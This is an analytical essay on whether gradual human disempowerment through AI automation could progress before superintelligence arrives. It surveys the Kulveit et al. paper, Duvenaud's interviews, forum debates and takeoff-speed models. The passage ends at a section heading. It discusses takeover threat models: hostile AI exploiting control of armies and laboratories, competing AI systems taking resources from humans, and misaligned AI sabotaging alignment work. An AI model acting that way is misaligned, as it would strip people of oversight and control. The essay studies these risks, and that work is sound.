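# Is there enough time before superintelligence for gradual human disempowerment to unfold?

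## What is gradual disempowerment, and how long is it supposed to take?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human labour and decisions, without any coordinated seizure of power. Critics doubt that such a slow process would have time to unfold, because AI good enough to replace people nearly everywhere might soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity as a whole at every kind of thinking that matters for technology and strategy. Whether there is enough time depends on how quickly people would lose influence over institutions and how quickly AI would keep improving once it could do most human work.

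The idea comes from a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025), first circulated as *Gradual Disempowerment* and then published as *Position* in the proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Work on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly dealt with takeover, in which AI systems with their own aims seize control. *Position* describes another way humans could permanently lose control, in which ordinary, incremental improvements in AI are enough and there is no rebellion or sudden jump in what AI can do.

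### Why institutions serve people, and how that could stop

People influence the large systems they live in by deliberate means, such as voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence that nobody designed, because these systems cannot run without people such as factory workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it takes over labour and thinking.

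David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, puts most emphasis on people being needed. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He also cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies of musketeers were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. The Prussian elite disliked the change but gave way to it. If military need helped to produce educated citizens with a claim on the state, the end of that need might undo the result. Duvenaud offered this only as "maybe evidence", which seems right, since it is one of several accounts of where modern citizenship came from.

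People would lose paid work first. Economists usually reply that comparative advantage would keep people employed, since even a worker who is worse at everything can specialise in what he is least bad at, and someone will gain by hiring him at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that it holds once the cost of dealing with people is included. Nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour, because they need too much supervision and make too many mistakes. Adults could end up in the same position beside faster and more reliable machines, and a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would look reckless. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought this would take a long time. AI might have to be well above the human level, with factories and offices rebuilt around it, before people could find no work at all. This weakens the paper's case on timing, because the better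 AI has to be before people become redundant, the closer to superintelligence the process starts.

Competition keeps people from stopping this process. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision works more slowly than a rival that does not, and Duvenaud thinks a country that gives its citizens a real say would be at a similar disadvantage. Even if everyone in a society wanted people to stay in charge, each of them could still have good reason to hand the next task to a machine.

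Culture is the least developed part of the theory. In the past, groups whose customs served them badly tended to die out or copy their neighbours, and Duvenaud thinks this check has already weakened. AI adds a new source of ideas and norms, and in time AI systems may pass these among themselves with little human involvement. He gives a modest example from 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o and users who had formed attachments to it protested until the company gave way. He does not count this as disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted, but they were pressing a company to spend resources keeping an AI model running, which almost nobody had planned for.

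Losses in one of these areas make losses in the others harder to resist. People without wages have less money to spend on politics and can't threaten to strike. A government that depends less on voters can let automation go ahead over their objections. If AI produces much of what people read and watch, those objections may come to seem old-fashioned or selfish.

The argument is meant to hold even with intent alignment, which means that an AI system reliably tries to do what the person or body it serves wants. Good AI advisers would help people see the danger and organise against it, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he cautions that people often see a disaster coming and fail to stop it, as before the First World War, and that a government may not allow its citizens an AI that is really good at organising protest against that government.

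### A state that lives on AI profits

A government that raises most of its revenue by taxing wages and what wage-earners spend collects more when its people are healthy, educated and free to change jobs. Even a cynical finance minister therefore has reason to pay for schools and to end a general strike quickly, by making concessions if necessary.

If companies replace most of their staff with AI, output rises, wages shrink as a share of it, and the government shifts its taxes to the profits of the companies that run the AI. It uses part of the money to pay everyone a basic income. Life may be very good, with cheap goods and better services. But most citizens now cost the state money instead of providing its revenue. Educating adults who will never work doesn't increase that revenue, and people without jobs can't reduce it by striking.

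Politics changes too. People who earn their own living can get richer without taking from others, but when nearly everyone lives on a government payment, the main way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay your group more. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, and he doubts that a state could tolerate today's forms of protest if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had time for them. He recalls the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the Covid pandemic and blocked it for weeks. Protesters in an automated economy would have no trucks to block a city with. The government would have more reason to restrict protest and, with automated police and soldiers, would find it easier. It could take each step by ordinary legislation, and any party in office would face the same pressure.

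Oil states are the closest thing to a test of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family provides comfortable jobs but little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed to sharing the wealth. So citizens can keep power even when a country's income does not depend on their work, at least where democratic institutions are already strong. But the comparison understates the danger, because both countries still need people to do most things other than produce oil.

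The pressure from rival states is open to dispute too. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker presented work on how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a game-theoretic model in which exactly two powers reach a stable balance and keep spending heavily on welfare. Because the outcome depends on the number of rivals, nobody can yet say how much competition would limit welfare spending, let alone how quickly.

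### What the authors assume about time

"Gradual Disempowerment" defines its scenario by the absence of a sudden jump in AI capability, and it doesn't estimate how many years the process would take. But the scenario requires people to be out of work long enough for tax systems, political parties, armies and habits of mind to adjust to people no longer being needed. Duvenaud acknowledged this on 31 January 2025, in an online discussion after the paper's release. He wrote that the paper assumes "a sustained period of technological unemployment", meaning unemployment caused by machines doing the jobs, and that "arguing that things are likely to move faster would be a good objection".

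This concession matters because it means that critics who object to the timing are disputing one of the paper's premises, not misreading it. Their objection doesn't rule out the mechanism where that premise holds. A critic can accept every step from lost wages to lost votes and still think that other events will happen before the process is complete.

He later described the process in more detail but still gave no timeline. In the interview, recorded in August 2025, he said that disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways. He expects it to continue for a while, perhaps until much of the military is automated or people have lost touch with the workings of the state, and then to be overtaken by something quick, such as a coup. His most likely future, according to the highlights Wiblin published, is that the world gets "some way along gradual disempowerment" and then either fails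 at alignment or suffers a much faster takeover. So although he co-wrote the paper, he does not expect the slow process to run to its end. He described the paper's point as conditional, that people could lose control to a similar degree even if nothing fast ever happened.

People would also lose different kinds of power at different speeds, and political power could be gone well before they face serious material danger. Duvenaud thinks there may be a long, comfortable period in which people have little influence but plenty of everything else. The material danger would come later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again and people must compete with machines for it.

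It is hard to say how many years gradual disempowerment would take, because its pace depends partly on economic growth. Duvenaud speaks of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At growth of 3 per cent a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy, one doubling takes about 23 years and ten take more than two centuries. If AI made the economy double every year, ten doublings would take a decade. Faster growth would speed up at least the material part of the process, but elections, courts and loyalties might not change faster by the same factor.

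He did estimate a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. That estimate covers sudden routes as well as gradual ones, and it rests on a broad view about competition (whatever grows fastest tends to replace everything else), so it is little help in judging how long the erosion takes. He also remarks, more usefully for timing, that people now have a good deal of influence but coordinate badly, and that later they will have less influence while AI makes coordination easier. He does not know which change will come first, and he thinks the outcome depends heavily on it.

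Duvenaud has fairly consistently placed the main part of the process after artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 interview, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, deals with disempowerment in that period. By October 2026 the subject had reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now, and one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". This urgency is compatible with almost any speed, because a process that is hard to reverse calls for early preparation whether it takes four years or forty.

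### The two durations

If the erosion comes after AGI, it falls in the period that the critics expect to be short. The starting point here is broad automation, the stage at which AI can do most jobs, including most research, as well as people and more cheaply. The interval is the time between broad automation and superintelligence. Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. Duvenaud expects AI to improve gradually, without a great leap, and to spread roughly according to who already has power, with people using it mostly for their own ends.

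Let *E* be the time that the erosion still needs, counted from broad automation, and *T* the time from broad automation to superintelligence. The erosion can finish before superintelligence only if *E* is smaller than *T*. Suppose that it needs twenty years and proceeds evenly. It would finish if superintelligence arrived after thirty years. If superintelligence arrived after two years, people would by then have lost a tenth of what they stood to lose, and superintelligence would determine what happened to the rest in some other way.

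Both quantities are simplifications. Erosion that begins before broad automation makes *E* smaller, and the small beginnings that Duvenaud sees today would count as early erosion. The pace may also be uneven, since an automated army could remove in a year a safeguard that had held for centuries. Even partial erosion matters, because in the future that Duvenaud thinks most likely, it leaves people less able to prevent a sudden loss of influence.

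The paper gives no estimate of *T*, and some of the people building AI now talk as if it might be close to zero. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026), an essay written three weeks after its author moved to San Francisco, reports that many circles there discuss self-improving AI systems, with each generation building the next until one is superintelligent, as perhaps only a few months away. Such talk is weak evidence about dates, but if it is even roughly right, *T* is far shorter than the time any country has yet taken to rebuild its tax system, its army and its idea of what citizens are for.

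## Why might superintelligence arrive before the slow process gets far?

The timing objection to gradual disempowerment, which Duvenaud accepts as a legitimate one, is that *T*, the time from broad automation to superintelligence, will be too short for people to lose much of their influence step by step. It has three premises:

1. AI that can replace people in most jobs can also do AI research.
2. Once AI does that research, superintelligence follows soon.
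3. Superintelligence then determines what happens next, and the slow process goes no further.

The claim that AI could do the research is the least doubtful of these. Broad automation includes most research by definition, and AI research may be easier to automate than nursing or plumbing because people do it on computers and can often test results quickly. Companies might automate it while most people still have jobs, which would make *T* even shorter. People mostly disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow.

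### A story that starts too late

A short, clear version of the objection appears in the comments under *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a forum post arguing that markets are already superintelligent. The post probably predates the paper, and nobody in the discussion mentions gradual disempowerment by name, but one commenter describes a very similar process. In this account, companies that rely on AI beat companies that rely on people. The poor lose out first, which seems fine to the rich, but the process has no natural stopping point. Eventually AI can do every job, including fighting wars, and robots richer than any human buy up the farmland to build servers on it.

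Another commenter replies that the story will not play out, because somebody will build superintelligence early on and it would have no reason to let the rest continue. The commenter also doesn't expect the story to begin "more than a few months before a superintelligence is likely to be built". That is a much stronger claim, and it would be wrong if AI pushed large numbers of people out of the economy for years and no superintelligence followed. The commenter gives no calculation to support the estimate of a few months.

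Even so, the commenter values the story as exploratory engineering, which LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* describes as working out what future technology could do rather than designing something to manufacture. A physicist in 1920 could have shown that a rocket can reach the Moon without predicting that anyone would build one. Similarly, the economic story can show that ordinary competition is enough to disempower people, even if something else happens first. But the story fails as a forecast if superintelligence comes early. Duvenaud and the commenter disagree less than they seem to, because Duvenaud also describes his paper's point as conditional.

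### The software feedback loop

People who expect a short interval before superintelligence usually cite a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then makes further improvements faster.

Let *S* be the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. If AI does all the research, research effort rises in step with *S*. More effort speeds up progress, but less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Call the return to effort λ, so that doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find as the software improves. Call the rate at which this happens β, so that each doubling of *S* divides the pace by 2^β. Together these give

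percentage growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(λ−β),

where *k* is a constant that sets the initial speed. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are equal, *S* doubles at regular intervals, and if β is larger, each doubling takes longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes three months. After that doubling, the extra effort multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by about 0.76. Progress is then about 15 per cent faster overall, so the second doubling takes 2.6 months, or 0.87 times as long as the first. Each later doubling shortens by the same factor. Five doublings would take just under a year, and ten would take about 17 months and make the software a thousand times better. An infinite series of doublings would take about 23 months.

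No real system would improve without limit in 23 months, because computing power or the time needed for experiments would eventually hold it back. *T* depends on how long a large but finite improvement takes, which the table shows for a thousandfold improvement.

| Difference between λ and β | First doubling takes 3 months | First doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (progress speeds up) | 17 months | 6 years |
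| 0 (steady doubling) | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 (progress slows down) | 5 years | 20 years |

In these cases, the length of the first doubling matters just as much as whether λ exceeds β, the question behind much of the argument about self-improving AI. With a first doubling of three months, a thousandfold improvement takes five years even if progress slows throughout. If superintelligence needed a thousandfold improvement, a twenty-year erosion of human influence would finish before it arrived only in the slowest of the six cases, and only just.

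Nobody knows how large an improvement superintelligence would need, but Go offers a rough comparison. Between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best. One AI researcher who studied the published curves warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. The researcher estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, or five to eight doublings, if developers adapted the program to each level.

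The same researcher expects slower returns when AI reaches the level of top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing power. An improvement as large as the one in Go, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then require nearly 40,000 times as much computing power, or 15 doublings. If better software can substitute for more computing power and the first doubling takes three months, this would take 20 months if the doublings speed up, nearly four years if their pace stays steady, and about twelve years if they slow down. So the model is consistent with an interval of a year or two, but also with one of a decade.

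It also leaves out a lot. AI researchers who think twice as fast still have to run experiments on the same chips, and if chips are the bottleneck, faster thinking adds little and λ is low. There is also a limit to how much software can improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that faster progress in algorithms now would leave less to improve later, so the loop would run for a shorter time before computing power held it back.

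### How long forecasters expect it to take

The best-known forecast of a short interval between AGI and superintelligence is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It put AGI in 2027 and superintelligence possibly about a year later, in 2028, as Alexander and Kokotajlo explained in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast from launch day. The forecasters estimated that the remaining research would take millions of person-years. But a million AI researchers working at human speed would do a million person-years in one year, and they might well work faster.

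The researcher who examined the Go results expects a slower takeoff, lasting six months to a few years depending on where one starts counting, with some probability that it takes closer to a decade. Even a decade is short for constitutional change, but it is long enough for many workers to lose their jobs and for a country to hold two or three elections while dealing with the consequences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a scenario with no software feedback loop, in which computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than before. Even then, they expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If they are right, the world may change too fast for a process that needs several quiet decades, even if superintelligence does not arrive early. But new technology could also speed up disempowerment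 by giving governments automated police and armies sooner, so their estimate does not clearly favour either side.

### Superintelligence without broad automation first

Another version of the objection doesn't depend on mass automation. A safety researcher who works on brain-like AI argues that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI that learns in a way that resembles the human brain, not from language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. The researcher expects few people to pay attention to this new AI until it can do something that language models can't. After that, the researcher thinks, turning it into superintelligence may take between zero and thirty person-years of work, compared with the millions in AI 2027.

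Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, which makes them useful early but ties them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would instead have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but no language model would do this if its training data contained no grammar. On this view, a system that can reach human understanding without copying it can go further with little extra work. The researcher thinks such a system would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and that a single training run might be enough, perhaps within a week.

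The two versions of the objection predict a short takeoff for opposite reasons. In AI 2027, improving AI is hard and gets harder, but AI's own contribution to the work grows even faster. In the brain-like version, the last stretch is easy, and the feedback loop only shortens a period that was already brief. The new AI would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could train it, which would make a deliberate slowdown very hard to organise. Superintelligence could arrive while its developers were still testing it and most people still had their jobs, so gradual disempowerment would have hardly begun.

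The researcher who expects a slower takeoff replies that a weak version of any new method usually comes first. Developers would combine it with language models, run it in huge data centres and profit from it well before they had made it efficient. Their first system to match a top expert might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. Evolution provides some support for this view, because it works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain is probably many useful parts rather than a single trick. One reply is that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they fit the last piece.

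Sudden breakthroughs do happen. The brain-like version's proponent cites wheels on suitcases and the nuclear chain reaction, but concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. This version also depends on language models stopping well short of doing most jobs. The more work they take over before a new method appears, the more time the slow process has had.

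### Smooth progress can still be fast

Kulveit rejects the idea of a sharp line between weak AI and AI that changes everything. According to a sympathetic account of his view, AI improves more or less continuously, and so does the work of aligning it with what people want. On this account, researchers will never be able to hand the remaining problems to a trustworthy AI and stop working on them. People will have to stay involved for many decades at least, and AI that seems perfectly aligned may cause harm that appears only over longer periods.

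One reply is that continuous progress can still be very fast. The person who made it was talking mainly about alignment, which might improve smoothly and still be good enough within months or a few years, but the point applies equally to AI capabilities. In the worked example above, *S* grows a thousandfold in 17 months without ever jumping. So to argue that the slow process would have decades to unfold, Kulveit's side needs some reason why progress would be slow as well as smooth.

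The same account suggests that AI could replace most workers well before it is better than people at everything. This could happen because companies build profitable AI, which may lack abilities that are hard to learn from data, such as the ability to study messy problems like gradual disempowerment itself. But AI companies also have a strong incentive to build systems that are good at AI research, where results are relatively easy to score, and those systems could shorten that period. AI might still lack the abilities needed to notice that institutions are slipping out of human control, which would make gradual disempowerment harder to prevent without giving it much more time to unfold.

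An online essayist also defends slow progress, arguing that superintelligence has always implied a large gap between the newest AI and everything before it. Developers can avoid such gaps by taking small steps, testing each new model, and having the most capable trusted systems supervise the next model, using far more resources than it has. The essayist thinks this makes a sudden takeover fairly unlikely, and so fears gradual disempowerment most. That problem has no good solutions yet, in the essayist's view, but there is more time to look for them.

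In the author's example, each generation can safely build a successor 1.1 times as smart as itself, so multiplying ability by a thousand takes 73 steps. If each step took a month of testing, the chain would last six years, and if each took a week, it would last about 17 months. Small steps therefore make the process slow only if developers spend a long time on each. The author expects the leading companies to be careful when they have evidence that a powerful system is misaligned. But in several war games at the AI Futures Project, AI systems warned their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the executives pressed on because rivals would not wait. War games are weak evidence of how real executives would act, especially when the organisers are forecasters who already worry about a race, but these games represent the same competitive pressure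 that gradual disempowerment depends on.

One of the essay's critics thinks it should define superintelligence by whether AI has overtaken humanity as a whole, however small the last step was. In this view, weaker AI systems make humanity stronger as long as humanity is the better strategist. Once a superintelligence is the better strategist, it can use those systems for its own ends or shut them down and take their chips. Small steps that each seem reversible could still lead to that point.

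Yet this critic agrees that gradual disempowerment is the baseline for language models until somebody finds a way for AI to learn deep skills quickly. That breakthrough could happen at any moment and lead to an irreversible loss of control within months. Losing control might take longer if the breakthrough came now, but probably not if it came after 2030 to 2035, when there will be far more computing power and many robots.

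This leaves the slow process much more time than the comment about a few months does, but how much more depends on chance. If the probability of a breakthrough were 10 per cent a year, the chance of going twenty years without one would be about one in eight. At 2 per cent a year, it would be two in three. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, and past progress in language models is a poor guide because the breakthrough would depart from it.

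## Could humans still lose power gradually if superintelligence comes soon?

Suppose that humans would lose influence at a steady rate over the twenty years after broad automation, but superintelligence arrives after two. Only a tenth of the loss would have happened by then. Gradual disempowerment would matter little if it really takes about twenty years, if the first tenth makes little difference, and if superintelligence stops the rest. Defenders of the slow scenario dispute all three conditions.

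### How fast a gradual loss could be

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes "gradual" to mean slower than a sudden takeover. He compares it with a "slow" takeoff, which can last only a handful of years, and he doesn't expect gradual disempowerment to take many years either. David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, also expects competition to force humans to hand power to AI within a few years.

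Mowshowitz expects that the pressure to drop human approval will work at every level, from individuals to governments, so that people will own many AI systems they no longer direct. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen missed this in his response to the paper by assuming that whoever owns an AI system controls it.

Mowshowitz also separates the moment when humanity has no realistic way back from the moment when people die. He quotes Davidad, an AI researcher who expects an irrecoverable loss of control in 1 to 5 years but extinction only in 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. Benjamin Todd, who summarized the paper, suggested the process might take 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

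If superintelligence follows broad automation by two years, only the lower end of Davidad's range clearly fits in that gap. But Davidad was counting from the time of writing, so some of those years may pass before broad automation begins. None of these estimates is backed by a calculation, and the shortest are short partly because they cover the time until the loss of power becomes irreversible, rather than until it is complete. That point of no return would be very hard to observe. Mowshowitz even allows that humanity may have passed it already, when the AI model r1 became freely available. It is hard to see what evidence could count against such a loose estimate.

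### What a partial loss does to the risk of takeover

Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote the paper, says he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it raises the risk of takeover. If he is right, the process can matter a great deal even if superintelligence interrupts it after two years, because people may have spent those years putting AI in charge of their armies.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a forum post, describes how a gradual loss of human power might help a hostile AI. It responds to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that taking over the world involves too many steps that require capital and dealings with unpredictable systems. The post compares AI to a tiger cub, which people should judge by what it will be able to do in a year. By the time AI is dangerous, it may already run the armed forces, the media, biological laboratories and critical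 infrastructure. People would already have given it the capital and access it needed. One reader doubts that control of the military and the laboratories would be enough to kill most of humanity, but an AI could take permanent control without doing so.

How much the partial loss matters depends on how well intact institutions could resist. If a hostile superintelligence would succeed nine times in ten against strong institutions and every time against weakened ones, the erosion would add only ten percentage points to the risk. If it would succeed one time in ten against strong institutions and four times in ten against weakened ones, the erosion would account for three quarters of the risk in the weakened society. So Douglas's reason carries most weight if superintelligence is dangerous but beatable. Many people who make the timing objection think superintelligence would be overwhelming,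 so his argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a related account of slow damage followed by a sudden end. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a process in which many lesser harms from AI, including manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, weaken economic and political systems until they can no longer absorb shocks. The harms slowly converge and set off a chain of events from which society can't recover. Some of this damage could start well before broad automation, since surveillance and manipulation don't require AI that can do most jobs. Kasirzadeh's process ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working very well without serving people.

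Jedlička thinks neither account is likely to unfold as written, because people in them hardly fight back. Both include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would limit it. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Gradual scenarios also tend to assume that AI spreads similarly everywhere. Jedlička expects the European Union's social protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce quite different results from the American approach.

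The historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the English farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička also points to American screenwriters, who went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, and expects highly skilled workers to organise more effectively than earlier victims of automation. These cases make it hard to believe that the public would stay passive, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them. If people lose that leverage early, a later revolt will be much weaker.

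Jedlička mainly proposes that society could reach a breaking point before the technology does. People who expect superintelligence might react strongly enough to redirect or stop AI development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This would delay superintelligence, but probably also the replacement of workers, so we can't infer from it which would finish first. Jedlička gives no dates and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

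Some of the same history supports Douglas. Early choices can be hard to reverse even when politics shaped them more than technical merit did, because people build habits and investments around them. Parliament settled a dispute over Britain's railway gauge in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. A government that automates its army in a hurry may find that just as hard to undo.

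### If superintelligence does not end the process

The forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* suggests that most of the loss of human power would happen after superintelligence arrives. Its author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after a takeoff that went fairly well. The guess also includes futures in which people become digital copies without clearly consenting, or have to give up their humanity much sooner than they would like.

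The range rests on generous assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, and that experiments on AI near the human level show reasonably well how slightly stronger systems will behave. It also assumes that people keep some control over superhuman AI for a while and use it to build defences against runaway self-improvement. But governments can't arrange a global halt, and nobody fully solves alignment, so nobody can safely use much stronger AI to fix the remaining problems. The author considers all these assumptions very unrealistic, along with the figure of 80 years, and offers the range as a guess for people who do expect such a world.

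In that world many AI systems compete and none is dominant. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few will try to take as many resources as they can. Their descendants inherit this tendency and multiply. An agreement to protect the Earth may hold while the solar system still has unclaimed resources. Once those run out, systems that spare something for slow and weak humans are outcompeted by systems that don't. The author takes much of this argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who is far less troubled by the result.

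All this could happen in little calendar time, because the author expects events to move hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to. At a thousand times the usual speed, ten years would bring as much change as ten thousand years do now. So humans could lose power gradually, over many generations of AI, within one human lifetime.

The author illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game about building factories on a planet with native creatures. The author tried to spare the creatures and lost a lot of time by giving up an oil field where a colony lived. When other creatures kept attacking an iron mine, destroying their small camp began to seem sensible and even merciful. A game is weak evidence of how AI would behave, but the author also cites the seizure of Native American land and the European division of Africa, where people with recognisably human values took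 what weaker people had.

Superintelligent systems might see the danger and agree to prevent it. The author, who admits to being very uncertain, thinks they probably could, but only while the systems that care about anything of value are still the strongest, and even a year's delay might be too long. One reader replies that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains but not all the consequences, and that trying to plan so far ahead could make things worse.

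If a single AI system or government came to dominate everything, this competition would stop, and so would the slow process. People who make the timing objection often have this kind of future in mind. If power stays divided, early superintelligence may only make the process happen sooner. Mowshowitz expects two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and avoid the early catastrophes. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future while AI outperforms them by a growing margin at nearly everything.

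### Whether aligned AI would protect people

One critic of the paper expects aligned superintelligence to make this kind of loss much less likely. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital, and their AI systems could invest it as skilfully as anyone else's. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax that pay heavily. Wealth would probably become very concentrated, but humans would still hold it.

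The critic also expects people to get good warnings. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and each of them could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser whether current policy was leading to disaster. Millions of AI systems could also spend years working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Slightly misaligned AI would either help correct its own faults or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the familiar problem of AI takeover. The critic guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

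The critic then tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading companies, spread across several rival blocs, sell AI to customers who prefer flattery to warnings. The companies stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth. The critic still considers this unlikely, partly because cultures often change as older people die, and in this future older people might not die.

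One reply is that owners would depend on the state more than workers do. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live entirely on investments can't if the state stops protecting their property. Formal authority also doesn't guarantee real power. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends them. AI that serves a state might likewise leave its leaders with little to do except sign documents. One of the paper's authors adds that leaders might knowingly agree to let their AI take over after a century in which they enjoy wealth and power, which would push their rivals towards similar bargains.

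The comparison with kings supports the argument for gradual disempowerment less than it seems to. As one reader points out, the English monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way after seeing Louis XVI executed in France. The two executions were 144 years apart. This history looks more like a long series of struggles than a smooth loss of power, and it gives no reason to think that humans would lose power to AI quickly.

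If AI is aligned, a short interval before superintelligence may help people, because they would get superhuman advisers while they still had votes and property and were in the habit of using them. After twenty years of gradually losing power, leaders might no longer be able to act on the same advice, or the public might have stopped caring.

### A race between two teams

Krueger models this competition as two teams, one of which insists that humans stay in charge. If waiting for human approval slows that team down, its rival will tend to win. The argument is strong only if human control keeps slowing the team down and it has no offsetting advantage.

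One AI researcher revises the model so that the careful team stops for a month to make its AI safe. The delay cuts the team's chance of winning with aligned AI from 1/2 to 1/6, but it happens only once. Afterwards the team's AI can act for people at full speed without waiting for their approval.

When the team's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/6, its odds go from even to 5 to 1 against. If it faced the same handicap three times in a row, the odds would lengthen to 125 to 1 against, a chance of less than 1 per cent. With a single delay, its chance stays at 1/6 however long the later competition lasts.

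The revision assumes that a month of safety work is enough and that the team can tell whether it has succeeded. It also treats people as still in charge when AI acts on their behalf without asking, which hardly fits the paper's argument. And if every new generation of AI needs its own month of safety work, the team is handicapped again each time and the result moves back towards Krueger's. But a single delay makes an agreement more realistic. If both teams stopped for the same month, neither would fall behind, and rivals who would never accept permanent human approval of every decision might accept a one-month pause.

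### What the order of events changes in practice

A commenter under *What if superintelligence is just weak* thinks people will favor different policies depending on how suddenly they expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. If that happens twenty years after AI first becomes dangerous, people have time to work out how to control it, and gradual disempowerment is a reasonable worry. But the commenter fears that people who accept this longer timeline will tolerate AI development at whatever pace the technology allows. Someone who expects a sudden jump has more reason to want development stopped beforehand.

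But concern about gradual disempowerment can also lead to a stricter policy. Mowshowitz argues that if countries can't agree to pause the development of AI, they have even less chance of agreeing to limit its use, which would require much more intrusive rules. The paper's proposals include taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of important decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. Mowshowitz objects that an AI system could pay a person to act as its front, and that human overseers who slow things down would probably lose their jobs. He adds that governments could enforce these rules only while AI is still weak enough. If superintelligence comes soon, that period may last only a year or two.

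The critic who expects aligned AI to protect people would leave most work on gradual disempowerment for later, because its effects would then be easier to see and AI could help, whereas a takeover might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it. This makes sense if people still have the power to act once the effects are obvious, but the paper casts doubt on that. The critic also suggests that the state give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new government decision each year. Voters are more likely to get such a law early, while politicians still need them.

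One LessWrong contributor thinks 1 to 10 per cent of the AI safety community should work on gradual disempowerment. The critic's guess that it is a tenth as likely as the alternatives gives a similar share, about 9 per cent, if effort is divided in proportion to likelihood alone. The share should be smaller if the work can safely wait, and larger if people will have lost the power to use its results by the time the problem is obvious.

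## How fast are AI research and the replacement of people moving?

By late 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had been a year or two earlier, while American unemployment was 4.0 per cent. The contrast favours the view that superintelligence will come before humans lose much influence, though neither figure measures *T* or *E* directly and the research figure is much less certain than it looks.

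### What METR found at Anthropic

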